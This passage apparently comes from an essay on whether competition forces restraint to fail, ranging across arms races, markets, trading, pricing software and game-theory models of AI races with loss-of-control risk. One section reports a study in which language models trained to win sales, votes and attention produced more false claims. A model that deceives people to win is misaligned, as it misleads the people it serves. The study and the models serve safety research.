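A large lead in hydrogen bombs could therefore have been decisive, and Oppenheimer's committee may have been too relaxed about it. But a first test does not give a country a large lead. To gain one, the Soviet Union would have had to build hundreds of bombs, and the aircraft to carry them, before the Americans caught up. York's estimate of a five-month gap matters more to the fourth premise than the power of any single bomb, because a rival that gets the weapon first can impose its will only if its lead lasts long enough to use.

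Whether a state can safely hold back also depends on what else protects it. When the United States gave up biological weapons and withdrew its short-range nuclear ones, it still had enough long-range missiles to destroy any attacker. A country with no nuclear weapons might have found it much harder to give up biological weapons such as anthrax. The American cases show a very strong country giving up weapons it could do without, so they are little evidence that one of Schmookler's peaceful tribes could safely do the same.

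Leaders have to make this judgement before the weapon exists. In 1942 the Germans and the Americans started from similar physics and reached opposite conclusions. Leaders also depend on advice from people who may want to build the weapon. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fear of a German bomb was genuine, but notes that it also helped him get the faster American programme he wanted.

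## Whether ruthless firms force others to copy them

The argument's fourth premise is that restraint can put a competitor at too great a disadvantage to survive. Markets are a good place to look for examples because firms go bankrupt every day, whereas states rarely disappear when they fall behind a rival. Some economists have argued that a market eliminates restrained firms even when no firm is trying to be ruthless.

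### Survival of the profitable

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, compared firms to travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Travellers on the other roads soon run out of fuel, so an observer who knows where the stations are can predict which road will still have traffic. Similarly, firms survive if they make money and close if they lose it, whatever their managers intended. If wages rise and every manager keeps the same number of workers, the firms that happen to use less labour will still have lower costs and be more likely to survive.

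Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the standard assumption that firms maximise profit. A firm might set its prices by habit or by chance. If its prices match those a well-informed profit-maximiser would choose, the firm prospers and can expand. Otherwise it tends to lose resources and needs outside money to keep going. Economists can therefore treat the survivors as if they maximised profit. In its strongest form, the argument implies that firms that don't maximise profit disappear, including those that give up profit for ethical reasons.

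Alchian's own claim was weaker. He wrote that survivors need "realized positive profits", which may be well short of the largest profits possible, and that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. A firm with profit to spare can therefore survive with some scruples. Suppose two firms start at the same size. The scrupulous one grows by 4 per cent a year, and the ruthless one grows by 6 per cent because it has more profit to reinvest. After 36 years the ruthless firm is twice as big as the scrupulous one, but the scrupulous one has quadrupled in size and has never been in danger. If competition had already cut its profits almost to nothing, the same scruples might have put it out of business.

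Alchian also thought that firms often imitate one another. Managers can't be sure which of their decisions made money, so they copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as the usual mark-up or advertising budget. They might copy a rival's ruthlessness too, even if it had nothing to do with the rival's success.

Long survival is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because a ruthless firm that has lasted for a century may have been lucky. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the two players are level again. If they toss once a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years.

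### Getting ahead by earning less

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that profit-maximising firms may not be the most likely to survive. A firm large enough to affect the market price can do something that lowers its own profit but lowers its rivals' profits more. This behaviour, which Schaffer calls "spiteful", reduces the firm's chance of survival by less than it reduces its rivals' chances.

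In a simple example, two producers have no costs and sell at a price equal to 12 minus their total output. If each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. This is an equilibrium, because neither can earn more by changing its output alone. If one raises its output to 6 while the other still makes 4, the price falls to 2. The aggressor then earns 12, which is more than its rival's 8 but less than the 16 it earned before.

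The rival can then adjust:

| Rival's output | Price | Aggressor earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (yields) | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 (carries on) | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 (copies the aggressor) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rival's best response is to cut its output to 3. The aggressor's profit then rises from 16 to 18 because the rival yields. It would have earned nothing if the rival had copied it. Output is a strategic substitute here, and the game resembles chicken.

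As in chicken, the aggressor has to convince its rival that it won't back down. Once the rival makes only 3 units, the aggressor would earn more by making 4.5 units than 6, so the rival may doubt that the high output will last. The aggressor could remove this doubt by signing contracts to deliver 6 units.

Aggression can also drive the rival out of business. Suppose each producer pays 10 in rent. When both made 4 units, each had 6 left after rent. If the aggressor makes 6 units, the rival can earn at most 9, which doesn't cover the rent. Once the rival closes, the aggressor can sell its 6 units at a price of 6 and earn 36. The restrained firm's loss is fatal here, as the fourth premise says, but copying the aggressor would have made the loss bigger. A rival with savings might copy anyway, since neither firm would then have any income, each would lose 10 in rent, and the aggressor may run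 out of money first.

Buyers benefit while the fight lasts. The producers would prefer to make only 3 units each, which would sell at a price of 6 and earn each of them 18. But either could then earn more by raising its output, so the producers face a prisoner's dilemma, and their failure to cooperate keeps prices down. Competition law therefore forbids firms to agree to limit output in this way. In the claim that all end up worse off, "all" means the competitors. For everyone else, a race between firms is a problem only if it wastes resources, harms people or leaves one firm in control of the market.

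### Racing for millionths of a second

High-speed trading is probably the clearest example of a wasteful race. When news raises the price of share-index futures in Chicago, sellers elsewhere briefly keep offering related shares at the old price. The first trader to reach them makes an almost certain profit, while the sellers rush to cancel their offers. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim pointed out in 2015 that many traders see the news at almost the same time. The profit therefore goes to the fastest trader, even if that trader knows nothing the others don't.

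One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut a message's round trip between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13. In the trade that Budish and his colleagues studied, a typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011. Traders had spent a great deal to act faster, but the profit from each opportunity hardly changed.

Suppose two equally fast traders split 10 a day evenly, and a faster connection costs 3 a day. If only one buys it, that trader wins every race and keeps 7, while the other gets nothing. If both buy it, they are equally fast again and each keeps 2. Buying is better whatever the other does, so both buy, and each ends up with 2 instead of the 5 they had before. Shops face less pressure to copy each other, because a shop that is slightly worse than its neighbour keeps most of its customers, while a trader who is slightly slower loses every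 race.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured how common these races are. Ordinary market records leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they show the winner of a race but not the losers. Aquilina and his colleagues obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including the failures. They found that:

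- The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute.
- The winner typically beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.
- Races made up about 22 per cent of the trading in these shares.
- The average race was worth only about £2.

They estimate from these figures that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's share markets. The estimate extrapolates a long way from one exchange in one autumn, but even a much smaller figure would explain why firms spend so much on speed.

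Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, but slower firms stayed in the market without catching up. Firms outside the top six made 58 per cent, by value, of the offers that the racers took. Aquilina and colleagues show that, in theory, a slow firm can break even if the gap between buying and selling prices is wide enough to cover its losses to faster firms. It can then survive without copying the racers, and ordinary investors pay for the race through worse prices.

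Exchanges usually handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that they instead collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and match them all at a single price. A trader with a lead of 10 millionths of a second would then benefit only if the news came at just the right moment before the deadline, a 1 in 10,000 chance. Otherwise, the slower trader's order would arrive in the same batch, and the two would have to compete on price.

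Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. Racers' profits were about 0.005 per cent of the value of all other trading, and investors paid just over 0.03 per cent in total.

A trader can't get this result by choosing to be slow. An exchange can change the rules for everyone who trades on it, but it may not want to. According to *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, a summary of a talk by Budish from the investment firm a16z crypto, modern stock exchanges make their money from data and speed rather than trading fees. Several exchanges have nevertheless proposed "speed bumps", small delays meant to reduce the fastest traders' advantage. When Aquilina and colleagues wrote, regulators had not broadly agreed on what to do.

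### A limit that helped the firms it bound

The US Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971. Economists often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma that the government solved for the tobacco companies. If adverts mostly persuade smokers to change brands, each company has to advertise because the others do, but all would save money if they stopped together. Antitrust law made it risky for the companies to agree to stop. In 1969 the industry offered to leave television and radio if Congress would protect it from antitrust suits.

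The companies did save money at first, and cigarette sales did not fall. According to the Federal Trade Commission, their spending on advertising and promotion fell 30 per cent, from about $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971.

The ban may have suited the companies for reasons besides ending the advertising race. Since 1967, the government had required broadcasters that ran cigarette adverts to air anti-smoking messages too, and most of these messages disappeared along with the adverts. New brands also lost the quickest way to become known, which protected the established ones. But the race soon resumed because the ban didn't cover other ways of competing. Companies put more money into magazines, billboards and promotions, and by 1975 their total spending had passed its 1970 level, before allowing for inflation.

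### Machines that match each other's prices

The tobacco companies needed Congress to restrain them all at once, but pricing software may let firms restrain one another without a law or even a conversation. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after such software became widely available in 2017. Its developers say it learns from past sales and competitors' prices, and most of their customers reportedly let it set prices without human intervention.

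No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures, such as how often it changed its prices and how fast it reacted to competitors, changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified. Because stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, the researchers estimated its effect from how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

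Clark and Ershov, two of Assad's co-authors, report in a shorter article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) that adopting algorithmic pricing raised margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, by about 15 per cent overall. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent if all of them adopted it, compared with similar areas where none did. Assad and colleagues found no increase in these areas if only some of the stations adopted it, or at stations without local competitors.

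Stations gained from the strategic software only when their competitors used it too. A station that adopted it did not pull ahead of neighbours without it and force them to catch up. Once every station in an area had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise.

A firm loses its reason to cut prices if its rival will quickly match the cut. If two petrol stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, each makes €10 an hour. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes all the customers, it makes €18 an hour until the other matches the cut, and €9 an hour after that. Over a 12-hour day, the cut is worthwhile only if the other station takes more than 80 minutes to match it. The price-cutter ends the day €15 better off if the other station takes three hours, and about €11 worse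 off if it takes five minutes.

This is the threat of retaliation from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and drivers pay for the stations' cooperation. But the evidence doesn't show that anyone intended this. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved. They also don't know whether competing stations used the same software, which might coordinate prices among the stations using it. Theoretical studies disagree, and some find that pricing algorithms can make competition fiercer.

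### Whether competition wears down ethics

The firms discussed so far have given up money or speed, but competition could also lead firms to give up principles. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explains how it could spread conduct that most people condemn, even among owners who dislike it. He assumes that owners value ethical conduct but, as with most things people value, choose less of it when they become poorer. If one firm hires children because they are cheaper, it can lower its prices. Its competitors then have to lower theirs, which reduces their owners' incomes and makes those owners less willing to pay for adult workers. Firms with no profit to spare must hire children too or close.

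The same reasoning predicts which kinds of corruption spread. Suppose two importers each buy goods for 100 and owe a tariff of 20. If one pays a customs officer 5 to ignore the tariff, its costs are 105 and the honest importer's are 120. At a market price of 110, the honest importer loses 10 on every sale. Neither the briber nor the officer has a reason to report the other. But if the officer demands 5 on top of the tariff, the importer's costs rise to 125, so paying brings no advantage over rivals and the importer has a reason to complain. In *When Competition Corrupts*, Basu models firms that can cut costs through corruption, perhaps by paying a bribe to avoid installing environmental safeguards. In the model, honest firms leave the market once it becomes competitive enough.

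Shleifer's other examples are executive pay, misleading company accounts and the commercial activities of universities. In the technology boom around 2000, a firm with an inflated share price could buy other firms with its shares, while a firm with honest accounts risked being bought. Shleifer therefore doubts that markets will punish the cheats in time. Appeals to conscience work best on organizations that can afford to act on them, such as a famous shoe brand or a rich university. He doesn't expect much from regulation either, especially where governments are weak.

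Still, he thinks competition is probably good for ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct and enforce it better. That may be true, but an honest importer could go bankrupt before then.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, challenge the first half of this account. In their model, more competition does not change how ethically firms behave, as long as firms can change their prices and care about the harm done by each unit they sell.

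Suppose a farmer could give her hens more room at a cost of 2 cents an egg, and she values the improvement at 3 cents an egg. If her customers don't care either way and she keeps her price the same, she sells as many eggs as before and gains more than she gives up, whether her profit on an egg is 20 cents or 5. The result also holds when customers do care. If they prefer the unethical product, a firm in a competitive market loses more of them by being ethical. But competition has also lowered prices, so each lost customer is worth less to the firm, and the two effects cancel exactly.

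This doesn't protect everyone. If competition has cut the farmer's profit to 1 cent an egg, she would lose a cent on each one if she gave the hens more room. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that the most ethical firms, and non-profit organisations, may have to lower their standards under intense competition. Firms that can't change their prices are another exception. Doctors who charge a fixed fee can attract patients only by offering something other than a lower price, so more competition leads to worse prescribing if patients want opioids they shouldn't have, and to better prescribing if they want a careful doctor.

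The two accounts differ mainly in whether owners will pay less for ethical conduct as their profits fall. Shleifer assumes they will. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the farmer values the hens' comfort at 3 cents an egg however little she earns. Shleifer's assumption seems closer to how most people spend money, although a large company's shareholders may hardly notice one bad year.

In a study published in 2023, Christoph Huber and his colleagues asked research teams to design experiments testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. They received 95 designs, picked 45 at random and ran them online with 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. With an effect that small, a random person from the competitive group would behave worse than a random person from the other group about 53 per cent of the time,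 compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect.

The results also varied across designs by much more than chance would explain. This is a good reason to distrust any single experiment on the subject, since a team that ran only its own could easily have concluded that competition does serious harm, or none. The experiments couldn't test Shleifer's main mechanism, in which falling prices gradually make scruples unaffordable, because none of the participants owned a business that might close. They do count against the idea that competition quickly corrupts most people.

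### Language models trained to win customers

Selection can change how software behaves, even though software has no income to lose. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes and attention on social media. For the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, and 20 customers simulated by another model chose between them. The researchers then trained the first model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

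Nothing in this procedure rewards lying as such. It keeps whatever wins, much as Alchian's market does, and the instructions even told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou then had a further model check the messages for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback. The second column shows how far the trained model's share of wins against its untrained self rose above 50 per cent, and the last two show how many of its messages contained false claims:

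| Model and task | Gain in share of wins (percentage points) | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. In their summary, El and Zou report the largest increase, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media, which amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, so winning did not always require spreading more. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results these figures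 come from two different versions of the training.

El and Zou checked one of the sales results with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. This suggests that the 5.9-point gain in sales was real. After training, 2.6 per cent of Llama's pitches contained false claims, so even if every one of those pitches won a sale that an honest pitch would have lost, false claims would explain less than half of the gain.

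The models never faced a competitor that changed its behaviour in response, so the experiment can't show whether one dishonest seller makes others dishonest. It does suggest that an honest seller with an untrained model would win about 44 per cent of sales against the trained Llama instead of 50, losing roughly an eighth of its business. The seller could win most of that back by training its own model in the same way and discarding pitches that contain false claims, provided it could detect them.

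## Whether the payoffs force AI developers to race

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, dismissed the idea that the United States and China might agree to hold back superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. He argued that if both governments understood the stakes, each would know that a lag of a few months could become permanent. Each would then be tempted to break the agreement and would expect the other to break it.

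American officials have made a similar case. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals don't quite match those of the people it serves.

Hunter Ash, an online commentator, argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to superintelligence. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, so it can strike back if someone attacks it. With superintelligence, Ash argues, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A country that abstained while its rival secretly built a superintelligence would have nothing to retaliate with, so the first betrayal could decide the outcome, as in the parable of the tribes.

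Formal models of such a race began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides once how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so every team skimps on it. The danger grows with the number of teams, their hostility to one another, and how much they know about one another's progress. But the model assumes that the teams are already racing to build the AI.

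### Two models from RAND

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries would choose to rush to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most work. In their model, exactly one country will develop AGI first. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. A country at the baseline pace has a chance *x* of beating one that accelerates.

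Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25 per cent. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent. That is worth a quarter of the 8-unit gap between first and second place, or 2 units. The game then depends on whether the shared cost is more or less than 2:

| Shared cost | Accelerate alone | Both at baseline | Both accelerate | Baseline alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
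| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |

In general, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If it is smaller, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, so the dilemma in the report's title is only one of two possible results.

In both, a country should follow a rival that accelerates, because the model applies the full penalty once one country accelerates and adds nothing if the second does too. If the second country's acceleration added more than 2 units to the penalty, that country would do better to stay at the baseline pace. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed penalty as an assumption that later work could change.

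They also consider countries that can change their pace while AGI is still some way off. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round of the prisoner's dilemma in the table, a country that breaks an agreement gains 2 × 10 per cent, or 0.2 units, before its rival responds. Both then accelerate until AGI arrives, and the country that broke the agreement loses 1 unit as a result. If the two paces bring equal returns in the meantime, restraint is stable as long as AGI has less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving before the rival can react. The rival also has to notice the breach, and Abraham and colleagues think cooperation would need strong verification.

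In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition. In Root's single-round game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, and so does adding sudden "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

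### The chance of disaster at which the game changes

Someone who builds an uncontrollable superintelligence would suffer along with everyone else. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, includes this risk in the payoffs. Winning the race is worth *W*, and losing it to a rival who keeps control of the AI is worth −*W*. If neither side builds, both get 0. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The winner loses control of the AI with probability *p*, a disaster worth −*D* to everyone.

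| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstain** | 0 | −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* |
| **Build** | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | −*pD* |

When both developers build, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, and only the risk of disaster remains. If a rival builds, building too is always better than abstaining, because a developer that abstains faces the same risk of disaster and is certain to lose if no disaster happens. The argument's third premise, that restraint does worse than following, is therefore true in this model.

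Against a rival who abstains, building pays only if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pD*, which means that

*p* < *W* / (*W* + *D*)

Below this threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. With *W* at 10 and *D* at 90, the payoffs are:

| Chance of disaster | Build alone | Neither builds | Both build | Abstain alone | Game |
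|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 | On the boundary |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |

Ash wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent. The threshold is 50 per cent only if disaster is no worse than losing the race. If disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1 per cent.

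The essay notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, and concludes that, on such estimates, cooperation with China should be possible. This follows only if they think disaster would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good. One commenter on the essay noted that someone who expects to fill the universe with their own values might not think so.

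How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the threshold, because a country whose rival abstains can't lose the race. Fear of losing therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how much a country has to trust its rival before abstaining. In this model, a country should abstain if it thinks the chance that its rival will abstain is at least (1 − *p*)*W*/*pD*. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the minimum is 81 per cent when the risk of disaster is 12 per cent, and 44 per cent when the risk is 20 per cent. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the 44 per cent would rise to 62. Aschenbrenner's fear of ending up permanently behind is therefore a good reason to demand strict inspections, but it doesn't show that inspections would be useless.

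### Testing the assumptions

Both sides in the essay's model agree about the risk. Suppose instead that the United States puts the risk of disaster at 20 per cent and China puts it at 5, and that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. China will then build regardless of what the United States does. The United States would have been willing to abstain alongside a rival that shared its estimate, but since China will build, it should build too. One government that thinks the risk is low is enough to start a race, much as one dominator was enough in the earlier models of fear.

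The model also assumes that neither side loses anything if both wait. But waiting could delay cures for people with cancer, and for the leaders making the decision as they age. Suppose mutual restraint is worth −10 to each side instead of 0, because of the cures and growth each side gives up. With *W* at 10 and *D* at 90, the threshold doubles to 20 per cent. Below a risk of about 11 per cent, both sides would prefer a race to mutual restraint, so the game would be deadlock.

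Another assumption is that the first superintelligence settles everything, so the loser's AI can do no harm. The essay's author accepts, in a reply to a comment, that the result changes if a second AI could also cause a disaster. Suppose that both sides' AIs are equally likely to escape control, independently of each other. A country whose rival is building then has to weigh losing the race against adding a second chance of catastrophe, and it should build only if *p* is below *W*/*D*. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this limit is about 11 per cent. Above it, a country should abstain even if its rival is building, so the third premise is false. The game remains a stag hunt only if *p* is between 10 and about 11 per cent.

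The case for following a reckless rival therefore depends on the rival's success ending the danger from everyone else. Unlike in the online race experiment, everyone shares the risk here, and following increases it unless the race ends when the first developer finishes.

### Two arguments that restraint serves self-interest

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the beliefs of those who want the United States to race. These people believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

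- A rival with nuclear weapons would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was complete.
- An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they lost control. A decisive advantage probably also requires a very fast jump in ability, which is when control would be hardest.
- Whoever controlled the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so even a victory could end American democracy.

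They conclude that the two countries face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The table swaps these last two payoffs for the country listed first, but the intended values are clear from the text. A country with these payoffs should hold back if it is more than 11 per cent sure that its rival will. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each country enough confidence to hold back.

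The paper also describes a case where a government would build anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own AI, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States abstains. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it should build. But if an agreement with inspections brought the 20 per cent below 10, the same government would abstain.

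Inspections have to reveal enough to reassure a rival without exposing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this is possible for superintelligence because it would need the very largest data centres, which inspectors could tell apart from those used for civilian AI. This is the weakest part of their case, because the companies that train the most advanced models also sell them to the public, so a civilian project and a superintelligence project may use the same buildings. They also warn that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

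Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add differences in ability. Each of two states either races, which brings a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins, or pauses, which brings none. Depending on the cost of losing control, the size of the lead and how much winning matters, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
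| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

Their formulas imply that two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between those thresholds, they are in the Trust world.

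The Subversion world goes against the argument that a strategic rival forces others to follow. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused, and losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. If the laggard races, a leader that pauses still wins about 62 per cent of the time, and those wins carry no risk of losing control. The leader therefore does better to pause, even though this lets the laggard narrow the gap. The laggard does better to race because it has little hope of winning safely.

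When both states pause in this model, one of them still wins, with perfect safety. A real moratorium would match these payoffs only if it ended in safe superintelligence, and a government that expected it to last forever would find it less attractive than the model's pause.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But Arbel and Tokson note that President Trump rescinded that order soon after taking office, so even if public concern has grown, the American government has moved the other way.

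### Firms that can watch each other and respond

The models of Roussel and colleagues and of the philosophy teacher allow only one decision. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle, but beyond that level a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. The firms are "pacing" when they advance together exactly as fast as safety research.

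Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the risk beyond the safe level is the same however far beyond it the firms are. If both firms race instead of pacing, each completes an extra half-year of development every year, which adds about 5 percentage points to the annual growth of both firms' profits. If one firm slows down while the other races, it gives up about 10 points, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. Fudenberg and Koh's result then gives three regions:

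| Annual risk of disaster beyond the safe level | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing only |

In the middle region, the risk of racing outweighs the benefit for the two firms together, but neither firm gains by slowing down alone, so this is another stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows to the safe pace while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its total payoff is about 1.5 per cent lower than if it had raced from the start.

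Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because it reduces what firms give up by waiting. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed, the two boundaries would fall to 2 and 4 per cent. Firms that care more about the distant future are also more willing to pace if the risk keeps rising as they race. Pacing doesn't require altruism, because the firms in this model care only about their own profits. The boundaries might be lower still if firms also cared about harm to others.

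Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm develops a model internally and when it releases it, during which its rival can't see the model. A firm can use this delay to build a lead, and its rival responds too late to take the lead away. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15 per cent, an annual risk of 8 per cent would sustain pacing even with a delay of eight years. At 6 per cent, pacing can be sustained only if the delay is no longer than about two years, and at 5.2 per cent the limit is about five months. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the risk is only just high enough to make restraint worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay.

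This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that knowing more about a rival increases the danger. The results differ because the models let competitors do different things with that knowledge. In the 2016 model each team decides once, so a team that learns the race is close can only take fewer safety precautions. In the 2026 model, a firm can respond when it sees its rival speed up, and a rival that expects this response has a reason not to speed up.

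### Three labs and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the difference between a race and a common rule. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Labs that reach the end of this period earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of them all. In the race, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, while the common rule sets one share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff.

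| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

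Racing labs refuse delays that would benefit them as a group. Acting together, the three labs would accept another month's delay if it cut their accumulated risk by 0.25 per cent, which is just enough to make up for getting their rewards later. A single racing lab would require a cut of 8.3 per cent. Its threshold is 0.5 percentage points higher because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and another 7.5 points higher because a month's head start takes business from its rivals.

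Nearly all the important inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are its judgements rather than measurements. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusts the strength of the contest until that share is an equilibrium. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for labs to race this fast, but it can't show that competition makes them do so.

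These results depend on the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule would reduce it to about 4 per cent, a much smaller benefit. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, going slower would only lengthen the time spent in danger, so labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following the common rule. The common rule would nearly halt capability research for more than five years, and Gan's payoffs leave out the labs' income during that time and the benefits to their customers.

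### What one lab's restraint achieves

Suppose one of Gan's three labs cuts its research share to the 0.06 per cent set by the common rule, while the other two remain free to choose. These two cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent rather than speeding up to take advantage. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is a large reduction but only 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. A milder limit of 10 per cent on one lab would reduce the risk to 68 per cent.

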